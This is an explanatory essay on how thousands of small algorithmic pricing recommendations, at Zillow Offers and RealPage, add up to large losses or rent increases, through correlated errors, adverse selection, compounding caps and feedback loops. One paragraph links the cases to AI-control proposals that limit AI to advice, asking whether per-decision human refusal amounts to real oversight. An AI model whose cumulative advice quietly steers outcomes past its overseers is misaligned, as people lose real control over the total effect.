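# How thousands of routine algorithmic recommendations can steer a firm into large consequences

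## Routine recommendations and the problem of their sum

An algorithmic recommendation is a specific action or number that software proposes and that a firm may adopt, change or refuse. Many ordinary business decisions, such as what to offer for a house, what rent to post for an empty apartment, or whether to pay an insurance claim, now start from one. The software is usually a statistical model fitted to past data, and it produces a new recommendation for each case. Although one recommendation seldom matters much, the combined effect of several thousand may be large, and a firm can arrive at it without anyone having chosen it.

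In the summer of 2021 Zillow, the American property-listings company, was also an iBuyer, using pricing models to make fast cash offers for homes, which it then resold. This business, Zillow Offers, took in $1.17 billion in the third quarter (Zillow, 2021) and sold 3,032 homes (Michigan Public, *Zillow will stop buying and renovating homes*, 2021), or about $387,000 a home. Suppose the model's offer on such a house is 4 percent too high, or about $15,500. Two competent appraisers could disagree by as much, so a reviewer who saw only that file would have no good reason to stop the purchase.

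RealPage, a Texas company, makes software that gives landlords daily rent recommendations for their available apartments. According to the Justice Department, a RealPage executive told a landlord that competitors' data can show when a day's increase could be $50 rather than $10. A leasing manager who planned a $10 increase might see a recommendation of $50 instead. On a rent of $1,800, the extra $40 is about 2 percent, and a sensible reviewer would let that through too.

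Zillow took a write-down of about $304 million for that quarter, lowering the recorded value of its inventory to what it expected to sell it for, and announced that it would close the business. Its Homes segment lost $881 million before tax over the full year (Zillow, 2022). The rent recommendations led to a federal antitrust suit against RealPage and to settlements by more than two dozen property managers, including a $50 million class-action settlement by Greystar, the largest American landlord, according to Rico (2025), in *Deal emerges from antitrust lawsuit that alleged landlords used pricing software*. RealPage reached a proposed federal settlement with no damages and no admission of wrongdoing, which leaves open what a court would have found.

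### From the model to the outcome

A recommendation takes effect only when the firm adopts it, unlike an automated action, such as a program posting a new price to a website without anyone approving it first.

A firm or its vendor fits a model to records of past sales, leases or claims, and the model computes a recommendation for each new case. Someone on the firm's staff then accepts the recommendation, which means adopting it in full or within a stated tolerance, or overrides it, which means making a decision that departs from it. A person outside the firm then has a choice too. A homeowner may turn down the firm's offer, and most did in Zillow's case. Zillow (2021) told investors that it bought from only about 10 percent of the serious sellers who asked for an offer. Each home Zillow bought had therefore passed through two choices, the firm's acceptance of a price and the seller's take-up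 of the offer. The record of the outcome, such as a resale price or a year of rent, joins the data used to fit the next version of the model. The proposed RealPage settlement would restrict this reuse of data. Rico reported that it would allow RealPage to train its software on landlords' nonpublic data only when the data are at least a year old.

Human review happens only between the recommendation and the decision. The reviewer sees the case and the recommended figure but usually not how the vendor fitted the model, and she learns the outcome too late for it to help her. Zillow, for example, based its offers on forecasts of house prices three to six months ahead. It bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter of 2021, so it could buy thousands more homes after making one offer before the resale showed whether that offer's price had been right.

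A firm can also have a manager set limits once instead of reviewing each rent. The auto-accept setting then adopts any recommendation within those limits without human review. Merrick Garland, then the US attorney general, said in a statement carried by Real Estate News (2024) that landlords who use the setting "effectively agree to outsource their pricing decisions to RealPage". Bloomberg Government's *Thoma Bravo’s RealPage Sued by US in Rental Collusion Case* reports RealPage's response that its software only suggests rents and that customers accept the suggestions less than half the time. Both statements could be true, since some landlords may accept nearly every suggestion while the average stays under half. Because a landlord can switch the setting off, its rents still start as recommendations, but for rents within the limits, the arrangement differs very little from an automated action.

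Some recommendations are also harder to refuse than others. The Justice Department alleges, as PBS reported, that a landlord's staff often had to go through several steps to reject a price RealPage recommended, including talking to one of RealPage's pricing advisers.

### What a recommendation changes

An acceptance rate does not measure how much the recommendations changed the firm's decisions, because it omits the baseline, which is what the firm would have decided without them. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) represents this baseline with notation taken from the statistician Donald Rubin's potential-outcomes framework. Decisions in the model are yes or no. The recommendation *r* can be 1, 0 or ∅, where ∅ means that the software gives no recommendation. *D*<sub>f</sub>(*r*) is what the decision-maker would do on receiving *r* from the algorithm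 *f*, given whatever else she knows. With two possible decisions for each of the three values of *r*, there are eight possible patterns of response.

Suppose two examiners review the same insurance claim. Without a recommendation, the first would deny it and the second would pay it, and each would switch only if the software recommended it. The software recommends denial, and both deny the claim. Both have accepted the recommendation, but it changed only the second examiner's decision.

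Influence is the difference between the actual decision and the baseline that is due to the recommendation: *D*<sub>f</sub>(*r*) − *D*<sub>f</sub>(∅) in this notation. The same subtraction works for prices. Suppose a manager, left alone, would have raised the monthly rent on each of four apartments by $10:

| Apartment | Baseline | Recommended | Posted | Staff response | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
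| A | +$10 | +$50 | +$50 | Acceptance | $40 |
| B | +$10 | +$50 | +$30 | Override | $20 |
| C | +$10 | +$50 | +$10 | Override | $0 |
| D | +$10 | +$10 | +$10 | Acceptance | $0 |

The manager accepted half of the recommendations. All the recommendations together moved her rents by $60 a month. A third of that came from apartment B, where she overrode the software but still set the rent partway towards its figure. An acceptance rate below 50 percent, such as RealPage claims, could therefore accompany a large influence on rents or almost none.

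Steering is a change in a firm's total outcome caused by many recommendations, whether or not anyone intended it. The $60 is a very small example. When decisions don't affect each other, steering is the sum of the recommendations' separate effects. Rents in one neighbourhood do affect each other, so there we have to compare all the rents with the recommendations against what they would all be without them.

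Nobody observes the baseline directly, because each apartment gets one rent on one morning. It can also be unclear which baseline to use. A landlord who gets no recommendation today will still post some rent, but Zillow could hardly have made offers on this scale without a pricing model. Its baseline for a given house might be a slightly lower offer or no offer at all, and the estimate of how much the model caused depends heavily on that choice. The subscript *f* is needed because people may respond differently to the same number depending on the algorithm that produced it. A manager who has found the software reliable for a year will probably respond to "+$50" differently from one who installed it last week.

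A recommendation can also influence people without persuading them. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) models decision-makers for whom departing from the advice has a downside in itself, such as a judge reluctant to overrule a recommendation of jail, or a doctor who fears the consequences of not testing a patient whom the software rates as high-risk. In the model, this makes people follow the advice more often, and their decisions then reveal less of what they privately know. If leasing staff behave this way, a firm cannot assume that staff who accepted a long run of recommendations independently agreed with each one.

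### Kahn's railway

The worry about how small decisions add up is much older than recommendation software. Alfred Kahn, an economist at Cornell University who later oversaw the deregulation of American airlines, illustrated it with the passenger railway that served Ithaca, New York, where Cornell is. The train was slow and uncomfortable, but it ran in every season and in any weather. When conditions were good, many people went by car, bus or plane instead. Each choice of how to travel was a small decision, but together these choices left the railway without enough fare revenue to cover the cost of the service. It made the large decision to close the line in May 1959, and the commuters were sorry to lose it.

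*The tyranny of small decisions* (Kahn, 1966) examines the difference in size between consumers' individual choices and the larger decision they add up to. A traveller who drives on a fine day in June assumes that the train will still be there in January, and his one trip will not end the service. Yet each such trip contributes slightly to its loss. If a hundred consumers choose *x*, and the market adds their choices up into a decision *X* that equals a hundred *x*, those consumers would not necessarily have voted for *X* if asked. Kahn thought that a consumer could fall victim to "the narrowness of the contexts in which he exercises his sovereignty". The ecologist William Odum applied the argument to the environment in 1982. Almost half of the marshland along the coasts of Connecticut and Massachusetts had disappeared between 1950 and 1970, through hundreds of small conversions and without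 any plan to destroy it.

In a later book on regulation, Kahn used the railway story to propose a test for market failure. Each resident asks himself how much he would have pledged every year, in prepaid tickets, to keep the service going. The closure was a market failure to the extent that the pledges exceed what people actually paid in fares. Kahn's evidence that they would exceed it was his own answer to the question, which is rather weak support. Retellings tend to make his claim stronger. Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) describes the result as one nobody preferred, whereas Kahn wrote only that the consumers would not necessarily have voted for it.

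The same caution applies to firms, because managers may have wanted a total that nobody approved as a whole. If they were eager to buy more houses or charge higher rents, the recommendations may have given them roughly what they would have voted for.

### A firm with one model

Kahn's travellers made their decisions independently, whereas a firm that sets prices with one model bases all of them on a common source, so a mistake in the model can affect every offer that depends on it. Driving to Syracuse on a clear day was also the right choice for that day, and the harm came from the combined effect of such choices on the railway. By contrast, an offer that is 4 percent too high is already a mistake, though one too small for a reviewer to catch.

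Moreover, a firm can make the large decision directly, whereas the commuters of Ithaca had no way to vote together on their train. Living Economics, a site that retells Kahn's argument, concludes that consumers escape the tyranny of small decisions only when they can choose among the alternatives as one big bundle, which markets do not offer them. A firm can choose this way because all its purchases end up on one balance sheet and its managers can set a limit on the total. But a target for the total is evidently not enough by itself. Zillow aimed to stay within 200 basis points (2 percentage points) of breaking even on its homes, yet by November 2021 it expected to miss breakeven by 500 to 700 basis points in the fourth quarter.

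The rent case is closer to Kahn's in one respect, because the disputed total is spread across many landlords who are supposed to compete. Each landlord can add up only its own rents, while the vendor that supplies them all is better placed to add up everyone's. Whether the result was unplanned is also in dispute. The Justice Department alleges that RealPage built in features to limit rent decreases and align prices among competitors, and if that is right, somebody intended the total. RealPage's lawyer, Stephen Weissman, told Rico's news agency that the company's use of landlords' data had led to lower rents and fewer vacancies.

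### Advice and control

Such cases also matter to AI safety researchers, some of whom propose restricting advanced AI systems to supplying information. Under these proposals, the system answers questions or makes forecasts but takes no action, and a human decides each time what to do. That human decision is a large part of the safeguard. The pricing models at Zillow and RealPage are much narrower than the proposed systems, and nothing in the cases suggests that the software had goals of its own. But the models were used in roughly the way the proposals describe. A firm could accept or reject each figure, and it did so over thousands of decisions with real money at stake. The cases can therefore be used to test whether being able to refuse each recommendation gives a firm control over their combined effect. They can also be used to test how much of that effect the recommendations caused, given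 that managers chose the targets, vendors designed the software, and the housing market moved for other reasons too.

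## Why small errors add up instead of cancelling

When a firm makes thousands of decisions with an imperfect model, the errors can be expected to cancel under certain conditions. A firm buying houses, for example, will pay a little too much for one and too little for the next, and the total should come out about right. An insurer relies on the same kind of averaging when it covers many unrelated houses against fire. But the conditions are easy to break, and a test of the model's average accuracy won't reveal some of the ways they break.

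### Shared and independent errors

Suppose a firm buys *n* houses, and write the pricing error on house *i* as *d* + *u*<sub>i</sub>. The shared error *d* is the same for every house. The remainder *u*<sub>i</sub> belongs to that house alone and averages zero, with standard deviation *s*, a measure of its typical size. Adding up all the houses gives

total error = *n·d* + (*u*<sub>1</sub> + *u*<sub>2</sub> + … + *u*<sub>n</sub>).

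Variance is the square of the standard deviation, and the variances of independent quantities add, so the sum in brackets has variance *n·s*² and standard deviation *s*√*n*. The shared part grows in proportion to the number of houses, while the noise grows only with the square root of that number.

Take, for example, the 9,680 homes that Zillow bought in one quarter, at $400,000 each. Let *d* be 4 percent and *s* be 10 percent. Both percentages are illustrative, not estimates of Zillow's errors.

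| Homes bought | Shared error, total | Independent errors, standard deviation of total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $16,000 | $40,000 |
| 100 | $1.6 million | $400,000 |
| 9,680 | $155 million | $3.9 million |

On a single house, the ordinary scatter is two and a half times as large as the shared error and hides it. Over 9,680 houses, the independent errors nearly cancel, as the firm hoped, and the shared error is about 39 times as large as the scatter that remains. Almost all of the remaining error is therefore the shared 4 percent error.

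### Correlated errors

Now set *d* to zero, so that the model has no lasting tendency to price high or low. The total can still be far off if the errors tend to go the same way at the same time. Let *ρ* (rho) be the correlation between the errors on any two houses, where 0 means no linear relation between them and 1 means that they move together exactly. The variance of the total is the sum of *n* separate variances, each *s*², plus a covariance of *ρs*² for every ordered pair of houses. There are *n*(*n* − 1) such pairs, so

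variance of total = *s*²[*n* + *n*(*n* − 1)*ρ*].

With *ρ* = 0.05 and the other numbers as before, the standard deviation of the total rises from $3.9 million to about $87 million. A correlation of 0.05 is very weak, because the error on one house would account for only a quarter of 1 percent of the variation in the error on another. But 9,680 houses form almost 94 million ordered pairs, and the formula counts the correlation once for each pair. Even a correlation of about one in ten thousand would double the variance of the total.

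Buying more houses does little to reduce the average error either. As *n* grows, the standard deviation of the average error falls toward *s*√*ρ*, here about 2.2 percent, but not below it. At this correlation, the errors on 9,680 houses average out only as well as 20 independent errors would.

Errors become correlated when many offers rely on the same forecast of the whole market. If a model assumes that prices will rise 6 percent before resale and they rise 3 percent, every offer that used the forecast is roughly 3 percent too high. In another quarter the forecast may be too low, and the firm makes an unexpected profit. The $87 million is therefore a possible gain or loss, while the $155 million is a predictable loss. The forecast errors might also cancel over many quarters if each were independent of the last. But a firm has only four quarters a year, and a bad quarter may use up the capital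 it needs to wait for a good one.

### Selection by the other party

A firm can also lose money on nearly every purchase even when its pricing model is right on average and the errors are independent. It buys only the houses whose owners accept its offer, and owners are more likely to accept when the model has overestimated the house's value.

Suppose the firm offers a house's true value times (1 + *e*), where *e* follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation *σ* = 5 percent. The owner knows exactly what the house is worth, is in no hurry, and accepts only an offer above that. The firm then acquires only houses for which *e* is positive. Their errors follow a truncated normal distribution, a bell curve with one part removed. Removing everything below zero leaves half the curve, so we double its height to make the probabilities sum to one again. The mean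 of what remains is

E[*e* | *e* > 0] = 2 ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>∞</sup> *x* · (1/(*σ*√(2π))) · exp(−*x*²/2*σ*²) d*x* = *σ*√(2/π) ≈ 0.798*σ*.

For *σ* = 5 percent, this is 4.0 percent, or nearly $16,000 on a $400,000 house. Over 9,680 purchases, it comes to about $154 million, almost exactly the loss from the shared error of 4 percent, even though this model has no shared error. A test on every house in the city would find the model unbiased, because the bias exists only among the houses the firm buys.

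An error of 5 percent is a reasonable assumption. According to a commentary in GeekWire, the Zestimate, the home value that Zillow publishes on its website, has a reported average accuracy of roughly 96 percent nationally. If that means an average miss of 4 percent in either direction, the standard deviation under a bell curve is 5 percent. Against fully informed sellers, a firm overpays by exactly its average miss, because these sellers accept only offers that are too high, and on a symmetric curve the errors above zero have the same average size as all the errors together.

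Lowering every offer by 4 percent only partly corrects the overpayment, because it also changes which owners accept. Only those whose houses the model overvalued by more than 4 percent now sell, which is about 21 percent of owners instead of half, and the firm still overpays them by 2.8 percent on average.

Economists call this adverse selection, where the better-informed party decides which deals take place. The winner's curse is a similar effect in auctions, where the winning bidder tends to be the one who overestimated the item most. It can occur even when the seller is uninformed. Suppose an owner who doesn't know what her house is worth takes the highest of three firms' offers, and the offers are unbiased with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation *σ* of 5 percent. The highest of three such errors averages 0.846*σ*, so the winning firm overpays by 4.2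 percent on average.

Real owners know something about their houses but not the exact value. Let the owner's own estimate have an independent error *η* with standard deviation *τ*, and suppose she accepts when the offer exceeds her estimate, that is, when *e* > *η*. The gap *e* − *η* has standard deviation √(*σ*² + *τ*²), and among accepted offers it averages 0.798 times that. On average a fraction *σ*²/(*σ*² + *τ*²) of the gap comes from the firm's error and the rest from hers. Multiplying the two gives an average overpayment of

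0.798 · *σ*²/√(*σ*² + *τ*²).

If the owner's estimate and the firm's both have a typical error of 5 percent, the firm overpays by 2.8 percent. If the owner's typical error is twice as large, the overpayment falls to 1.8 percent, and it approaches zero only as her estimate becomes useless.

Owners may also accept less than a house is worth in return for a quick sale, which makes the iBuyer business possible. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2020), in *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?*, examined sales from 2013 to 2018 in Phoenix, Las Vegas, Dallas, Orlando and a suburban county near Atlanta. iBuyers paid 3.6 percent less than other buyers for houses with the same recorded features in the same zip code and quarter. Suppose owners will give up 3.6 percent for speed, and the firm lowers all its offers by that much. If owners know their home's value exactly, selection more than offsets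 the discount, and the firm pays 0.4 percent more than the houses are worth. If the owners' estimates have a 5 percent error, the firm pays 0.8 percent less than the houses are worth.

The iBuyers in the study did better than this, earning a gross spread of about 5 percent between purchase and resale, before financing and maintenance costs. One reason is that they chose their houses carefully. A standard statistical model explained over 80 percent of the variation in the prices of their deals, against 68 percent for other buyers, who presumably also paid for things the model left out, such as a view or a well-kept house next door. iBuyers bought none of the quarter of houses that were hardest to price this way. Among the houses they did buy, the ones that were harder to price earned the lowest returns. Adverse selection would produce this pattern, but the pattern isn't proof of it, since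 houses that are hard to price may earn low returns for other reasons.

Buchak and colleagues also fitted a model of the housing market to these data and estimated that the hidden defects an iBuyer could miss amount to only about $1,490 a house. The 4 percent above is therefore better read as what can happen when sellers are well informed and the firm's errors are large than as the normal experience of iBuyers. Still, small losses could erase their thin margins. Tomasz Piskorski, one of the study's co-authors, writes in an article for Columbia Business School that a valuation error of just above 5 percent can be enough to attract the owners of problem houses and make an iBuyer's market share collapse. Zhang, Lu and Gui add in *iBuyer vs Agent* that a fast offer leaves no time for a thorough inspection, so the firm relies partly on what the seller reports about the property.

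Selection can also get worse without any change in the pricing model. When Buchak and colleagues simulated a very fast market, in which an ordinary listing sells in about 30 days, owners of good houses had little reason to accept a discount. About 80 percent of the houses that the simulated iBuyer judged sound and bought were actually low quality. The American market was close to this in June 2021, when the median home sold in under 30 days in about two thirds of metropolitan areas, up from 5 percent a year earlier. The researchers concluded that iBuyers should have been buying less then. They wrote this after Zillow had announced its exit, so it is more an explanation of the loss than a successful prediction.

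### Steps that start from the last step

Offers on different houses are set separately, but this week's rent for an apartment usually starts from last week's. Suppose a landlord sets auto-accept to allow any weekly increase of up to 8 percent, again an illustrative figure. Over four weeks, a rent of $1,800 can rise to $1,944, then $2,100, $2,267 and $2,449. Each increase is within the limit, but together they raise the rent by 36 percent (1.08⁴ ≈ 1.36).

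Only 4 of those 36 points come from compounding in the usual sense, where each increase is a percentage of an already raised rent. The other 32 arise because the limit moves up with the rent. If the landlord measured the 8 percent from the rent at the start of the month, the rent could not exceed $1,944, however many recommendations the software made.

A cap permits such a rise, but whether it happens depends on the recommendations, and a rent of $2,449 may find no tenant. Errors can accumulate well below the cap. If each weekly recommendation is too high by half a percent, or $9 at first, and the next one starts from the result, the rent is 30 percent too high after a year. Errors that are as likely to be too low as too high also accumulate this way. Independent weekly errors of 1 percent leave the rent off by about 7 percent after a year, because each week's rent includes all the earlier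 errors. If the software instead estimated each week's rent afresh from what tenants were paying elsewhere, last week's error would not carry over.

### Learning from one's own effects

New data corrects a model's errors only to the extent that the model didn't influence the data. If landlords follow the recommendations of rent-setting software, the rents it later treats as market evidence partly reflect those recommendations. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it is meant to predict.

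Ordinary machine learning assumes the data come from a fixed source, but in performative prediction the source depends on the model. Write *θ* for the model's settings and *D*(*θ*) for the data that appear once people act on its predictions. Retraining means fitting new settings to *D*(*θ*), using them, collecting the new data and fitting again. A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data its own use produces, so that retraining leaves it unchanged.

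Suppose a house would sell for *v* if nobody had seen an estimate of its price. If buyers and sellers see an estimate *θ* and give it weight *a*, the house sells for (1 − *a*)*v* + *aθ*. The firm then uses the sale price as its next estimate, so each round multiplies the error by *a*. With *a* = 0.5, an estimate 4 percent too high becomes 2 percent too high after one round and 1 percent after two. The firm will also overestimate its model's accuracy. The 4 percent error raised the first sale price by 2 percent, so when the firm compares its estimate with that price, it finds a miss of only 2 percent.

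Errors add up if something pushes prices the same way in every round. For example, owners might hold out for the estimate when it is high and ignore it when it is low, adding 1 percent to sale prices each time. Each error is then *a* times the previous one plus 1 percent, where *a* is the weight people give the estimate. If *a* is less than 1, the error settles at 1/(1 − *a*) percent, which is 2 percent when *a* is 0.5 and 10 percent when *a* is 0.9. If people follow the estimate completely, so that *a* = 1, prices rise by 1 percent a round without limit.

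At the stable point with *a* = 0.5, the estimate matches the average sale price exactly, so retraining changes nothing and a check against sales finds no bias. Yet houses are selling for 2 percent more than they would have without the estimate. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) distinguishes a stable model from a performatively optimal one, which has the lowest error of all possible models once each model's effect on the data is counted. Here the two coincide, and both are 2 percent too high, because both criteria measure error against sales that the estimate helped shape. The firm would need to know the baseline to find the 2 percent, and the sales records do not contain it.

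Perdomo and colleagues found conditions under which repeated retraining settles at a stable point. Roughly, the data must respond only weakly to changes in the model, as in the example when *a* is below 1. A later survey, also titled *Performative Prediction* (2023), describes similar results for several parties retraining at the same time, which is closer to a market where competing firms use pricing software. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) reports that when the response is strong, a single stable model may not exist, and a firm that keeps retraining could change its model indefinitely. The same paper proves that a broad class of learning methods reaches a form of stability however strongly the data respond. This stability does not guarantee the prices that people would have agreed on without the software.

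*Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead To Error Propagation?* (Fu, Jin and Liu, 2023) provides some direct evidence on the strength of the loop for house prices. It uses Zillow's updates to the Zestimate algorithm as a natural experiment, since an update changes the estimate for a house without any change in the house. Listing and sale outcomes responded significantly to the estimates, and Zillow's algorithm then quickly revised its estimates for the same house and for comparable ones. The loop therefore exists, but in the paper's simulations disturbances were short-lived and eventually faded, as in the example when *a* is below 1 and there is no continuing disturbance.

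This result is reassuring about one-off errors in a published estimate that buyers and sellers can ignore. It is weaker evidence about rents that a landlord adopts automatically, where the software's number could carry much more weight, or about an upward bias that recurs in every round.

### When errors do cancel

Suppose a firm uses a model to value 9,680 homes it already owns, and the model's 10 percent errors are independent, with no error shared across homes. The individual valuations are poor, but the total, about $3.9 billion, will typically be off by only $3.9 million, or a tenth of 1 percent. In this case, sellers have not chosen which homes are in the total, no valuation is based on another, and the valuations do not affect what the homes will sell for.

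Purchases meet these conditions less often. The errors have to average zero among the houses the firm buys, and a test on all the houses it prices cannot establish that. Any influence the errors share, such as a market forecast, has to be very weak, or the firm has to last long enough for good and bad forecasts to offset each other. When prices are set repeatedly, as rents are, each new price has to be tied to evidence that the software did not largely create. A firm can meet some of these conditions, for example by avoiding houses that are hard to price, as the iBuyers did, or by measuring a cap from a fixed date.

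Even errors that average zero cancel only if a mistake in one direction gains as much as the opposite mistake loses. When a firm buys houses, paying $10,000 too little for one roughly makes up for paying $10,000 too much for another. Errors in setting rents often don't balance this way. A rent 5 percent too low costs the landlord 5 percent of the year's income from that apartment, but a rent 5 percent too high may leave it empty for an extra month, which costs about 8 percent. The gains and losses can also fall on different people. If an insurer wrongly denies one claim and wrongly pays another of the same size, its accounts balance, but the first policyholder still doesn't get the money.

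## How a recommendation becomes the firm's decision

An error in a recommendation doesn't affect a firm until the firm acts on the recommendation. How much of the error reaches the final price depends on what staff do with the recommendation, which depends partly on how much work it takes to refuse it. *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al.* (2025), the Department of Justice's amended complaint against RealPage and several large landlords, describes one such arrangement in unusual detail. It quotes RealPage's training material and internal messages, but it is one side's account, and the department and RealPage agreed to settle before a trial could test it.

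### A morning with the rent software

The account covers two RealPage products, AI Revenue Management and YieldStar. Overnight, the software uses the landlord's own leasing records and data on its competitors to recommend a rent for each floor plan (all the apartments in a property that share a layout). RealPage asks property managers to review the results by 9:30 a.m. For each floor plan, the manager can accept the recommended rent, keep yesterday's rent or enter a different one. Keeping yesterday's rent counts as an override, as does entering a different one.

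A manager can accept all the recommendations at once, but she has to override them one at a time. She also has to justify each override in writing, and RealPage tells managers that preferring another price is not enough. The reason should be something the model could not have taken into account, such as nearby construction or renovations in the building. If a manager thinks the recommended prices for all 12 of a property's floor plans are $20 too high, she has to write 12 justifications, and her belief that the prices are too high may not be an acceptable reason.

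The property manager's overrides go to a pricing advisor. The advisor usually works for RealPage, though some landlords employ their own revenue managers, who must first take a multi-day RealPage course and pass a written exam. The advisor accepts the agreed prices within an hour. If he disagrees with an override or the reason for it, or if she wants to lower a rent that the software recommends raising, he takes the matter to the landlord's regional manager, who is typically her boss. Accepting a recommendation therefore spares her the risk of having to defend her judgement to her boss.

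Landlords who use the advisory service also agree to judge the software by revenue growth instead of occupancy. They agree to change their leasing agents' commissions to suit that goal, because agents paid for each signed lease have a reason to want lower rents.

With auto-accept, a landlord can skip the morning review for most rents. The default limits are a change of 3 percent a day and 8 percent a week, and the landlord can adjust them or turn the feature off. Another option, partial auto-accept, applies recommendations that exceed the limit only up to that limit. If the daily limit is 4 percent and the software recommends a 5 percent increase, the rent goes up by 4 percent.

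Under partial auto-accept, a daily limit may do little more than delay an increase. Suppose the software recommends raising a rent of $1,800 by 7 percent, to $1,926, and repeats that figure every morning. With the default limits, the rent rises to $1,854 on the first day, about $1,910 on the second and $1,926 on the third. The landlord has adopted an increase more than twice the daily limit without anyone having to approve it.

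Some landlords don't want auto-accept. According to the Department of Justice, RealPage trains its advisors to persuade these landlords to turn it on with the limits set at 0 percent. At that setting the feature never accepts a change, so the landlord gives up nothing at first. But the advisor then only has to persuade the landlord to widen the limits, rather than to adopt a new feature. In internal training, RealPage described the goal as building enough trust that clients would eventually let auto-accept run with limits wide enough to accept every recommendation.

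RealPage disputes this impression. In a statement reported in 2024 by the trade publication Multifamily Dive, the company said that its customers "always have 100% discretion" over recommendations and that it never punishes them for declining. It added that the software can recommend lowering a rent or leaving it unchanged. After the federal suit, RealPage's chief executive, Dana Jones, called the allegations baseless, according to Multifamily Executive's *Justice Department Sues RealPage for Alleged Algorithmic Pricing Scheme*.

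A design can leave a landlord full discretion but make that discretion tedious to use. The landlord may want some of that tedium. RealPage's customer is the landlord, not the property manager, and one customer said it valued the escalation step because it stopped property managers from acting on emotion. The regional manager, who decides the disputes that reach that level, works for the landlord, so the process could reduce the property manager's discretion while leaving the landlord's intact. But the department also cites a customer who complained that RealPage had made it hard to do anything but accept. Under the proposed settlement, landlords using auto-accept would have to set its limits themselves, according to the law firm Reed Smith, and RealPage could no longer discourage landlords from rejecting recommendations, according to the American Antitrust Institute (2026), a group that advocates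 stronger competition policy.

### How often landlords accept

RealPage counts a recommendation as accepted if the final rent for the floor plan is within 1 percent of it. By that definition, landlords across the country accepted an average of 40 to 50 percent of recommendations for new leases between January 2017 and June 2023. This agrees with RealPage's own public claim of less than 50 percent. The Department of Justice then widened the definition:

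| Final rent is within | Range if the software recommends $2,000 | Share of final rents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | $1,980 to $2,020 | 40–50 percent |
| 2.5 percent | $1,950 to $2,050 | nearly 60 percent |
| 5 percent | $1,900 to $2,100 | more than 85 percent |

The department argues that the wider ranges include partial acceptances, where a manager moved towards the recommended rent without adopting it. They probably do, but they also include refusals. If yesterday's rent was $2,000 and the software recommends $2,060, a manager who ignores it and keeps $2,000 is 2.9 percent below the recommendation. Her decision counts towards the 85 percent, although the software had no effect on it. When most recommended changes are small, most refusals will fall within 5 percent of the recommendation. To interpret the 85 percent, we would need to know how many of the previous day's rents were already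 within 5 percent of the new recommendation.

Press reports have given a much higher acceptance rate than RealPage does. The 90 percent figure comes from ProPublica, the investigative news organisation whose 2022 article first drew wide attention to the software. Citing former RealPage employees, it reported that landlords adopted "as many as 90%" of the suggestions, and in a follow-up it wrote "about 90%". Bisnow's *The Widely Used Algorithm Helping Apartment Landlords Jack Up Rents* then attributed a different claim to the same employees, that 90 percent of apartment managers using the software adopt its suggestions. That share could include managers who adopt only a few. Separately, the attorney general of Washington, D.C., Brian Schwalb, claimed in a suit that landlords followed the suggested rents more than 90 percent of the time.

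The 90 percent and 40 to 50 percent figures could both be accurate. "As many as" describes a maximum, which landlords that use auto-accept with wide limits might well reach. The former employees may have used a looser definition that included rents close to the recommendation, since more than 85 percent of rents were within 5 percent of it. Schwalb's suit concerned Washington, where landlords may have behaved differently from the national average. These are guesses, and the 90 percent figure can't be compared with RealPage's because it was given without a definition or a period.

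### Acceptance and influence

As the earlier example of four apartments showed, an acceptance rate does not measure influence. A simple model shows why. Let *R* be the recommendation, *B* the baseline and *w* the weight that the manager gives to the recommendation:

final price = *w·R* + (1 − *w*)·*B*.

The manager ignores the software if *w* is 0 and adopts its figure if *w* is 1. The software's influence is the final price minus the baseline, *w*(*R* − *B*). The remaining gap is the recommendation minus the final price, (1 − *w*)(*R* − *B*), and RealPage uses only this gap to decide whether to count an acceptance. The gap can be small because the manager gave the software a lot of weight or because she already agreed with it.

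Suppose the software recommends $2,000. A manager who would have charged $1,900 posts $1,980, which counts as an acceptance, so *w* is 0.8 and the influence is $80. Another manager, who would have charged $1,800, posts $1,940, which counts as a refusal, yet *w* is 0.7 and the influence is $140.

According to the complaint, one RealPage employee recognised part of this problem and explained that the spread between recommended and final rents measures adoption better than a count of acceptances. The spread distinguishes small departures from a recommendation from outright refusals. But a manager who would have chosen the same rent without the software would also have a spread of zero.

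The Department of Justice also objects that the acceptance rate misses effects that accumulate. Suppose the software recommends $2,000 every day for an apartment that now rents for $1,800. Each morning the manager starts from yesterday's rent and moves a fifth of the way to the recommendation, so *w* is 0.2. After *n* days, a fraction (1 − *w*)<sup>*n*</sup> of the original $200 gap remains. On the tenth day the rent is about $1,979, just outside the 1 percent tolerance. RealPage would have recorded ten refusals while the rent rose by $179. If the manager would otherwise have left the rent at $1,800, the software's influence accounts for the whole increase.

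The software still affects rents when a manager overrides its recommendation. Once the manager has set a rent for the floor plan, the software uses that figure to calculate a rent for each apartment and lease length, partly from data on competitors' supply. The department's lawyers conclude that this data would affect a landlord's rents even if the landlord overrode every recommendation.

The American Antitrust Institute gives a hypothetical example of recommendations influencing a whole market without being accepted. RealPage could recommend a 20 percent increase to every landlord, and each, expecting its competitors to receive similar advice, could safely raise rents by 10 percent. If the landlords would otherwise have left rents unchanged, *w* is one half. The final rents are about 8 percent below the recommended ones, so none would count as an acceptance even under the department's widest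 definition, although every rent rose by 10 percent.

*Individualized Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets* (Rebholz, Uphoff and colleagues, 2025) reports an online experiment with 129 people in groups of three. Each person played a firm that chose how much to produce in each of 25 rounds. The more the three produced in total, the lower the price. If each did what was best for itself given the others' choices, each would produce 24.75 units, but the group would earn the most if each produced 16.5. Some participants received no advice. Others received a recommended quantity based on what their competitors had just produced, and for one set of groups the researchers secretly lowered this recommendation by 8.25 units, the difference between 24.75 and 16.5.

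The groups with the lowered advice never came close to following it fully, and the gap between their choices and the advice did not shrink over time. Yet by the last round they produced about 6 units less per person than groups with no advice, and 3.4 units less than groups with unaltered individual advice. They also earned significantly more than the groups with no advice. They earned more than the groups with unaltered individual advice too, but that difference could have been due to chance. The participants were members of the public playing for small bonuses, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about landlords. But the experiment confirms that biased advice can shift a market's output even when people keep departing from it.

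### Estimating the weight

It is tempting to estimate *w* by checking how much the final price changes when the recommendation changes. The difficulty is that the baseline usually changes too, because managers and software respond to the same news. Suppose the baseline rises by *b* dollars for every dollar that the recommendation rises. The final price then rises by

*w* + (1 − *w*)·*b*.

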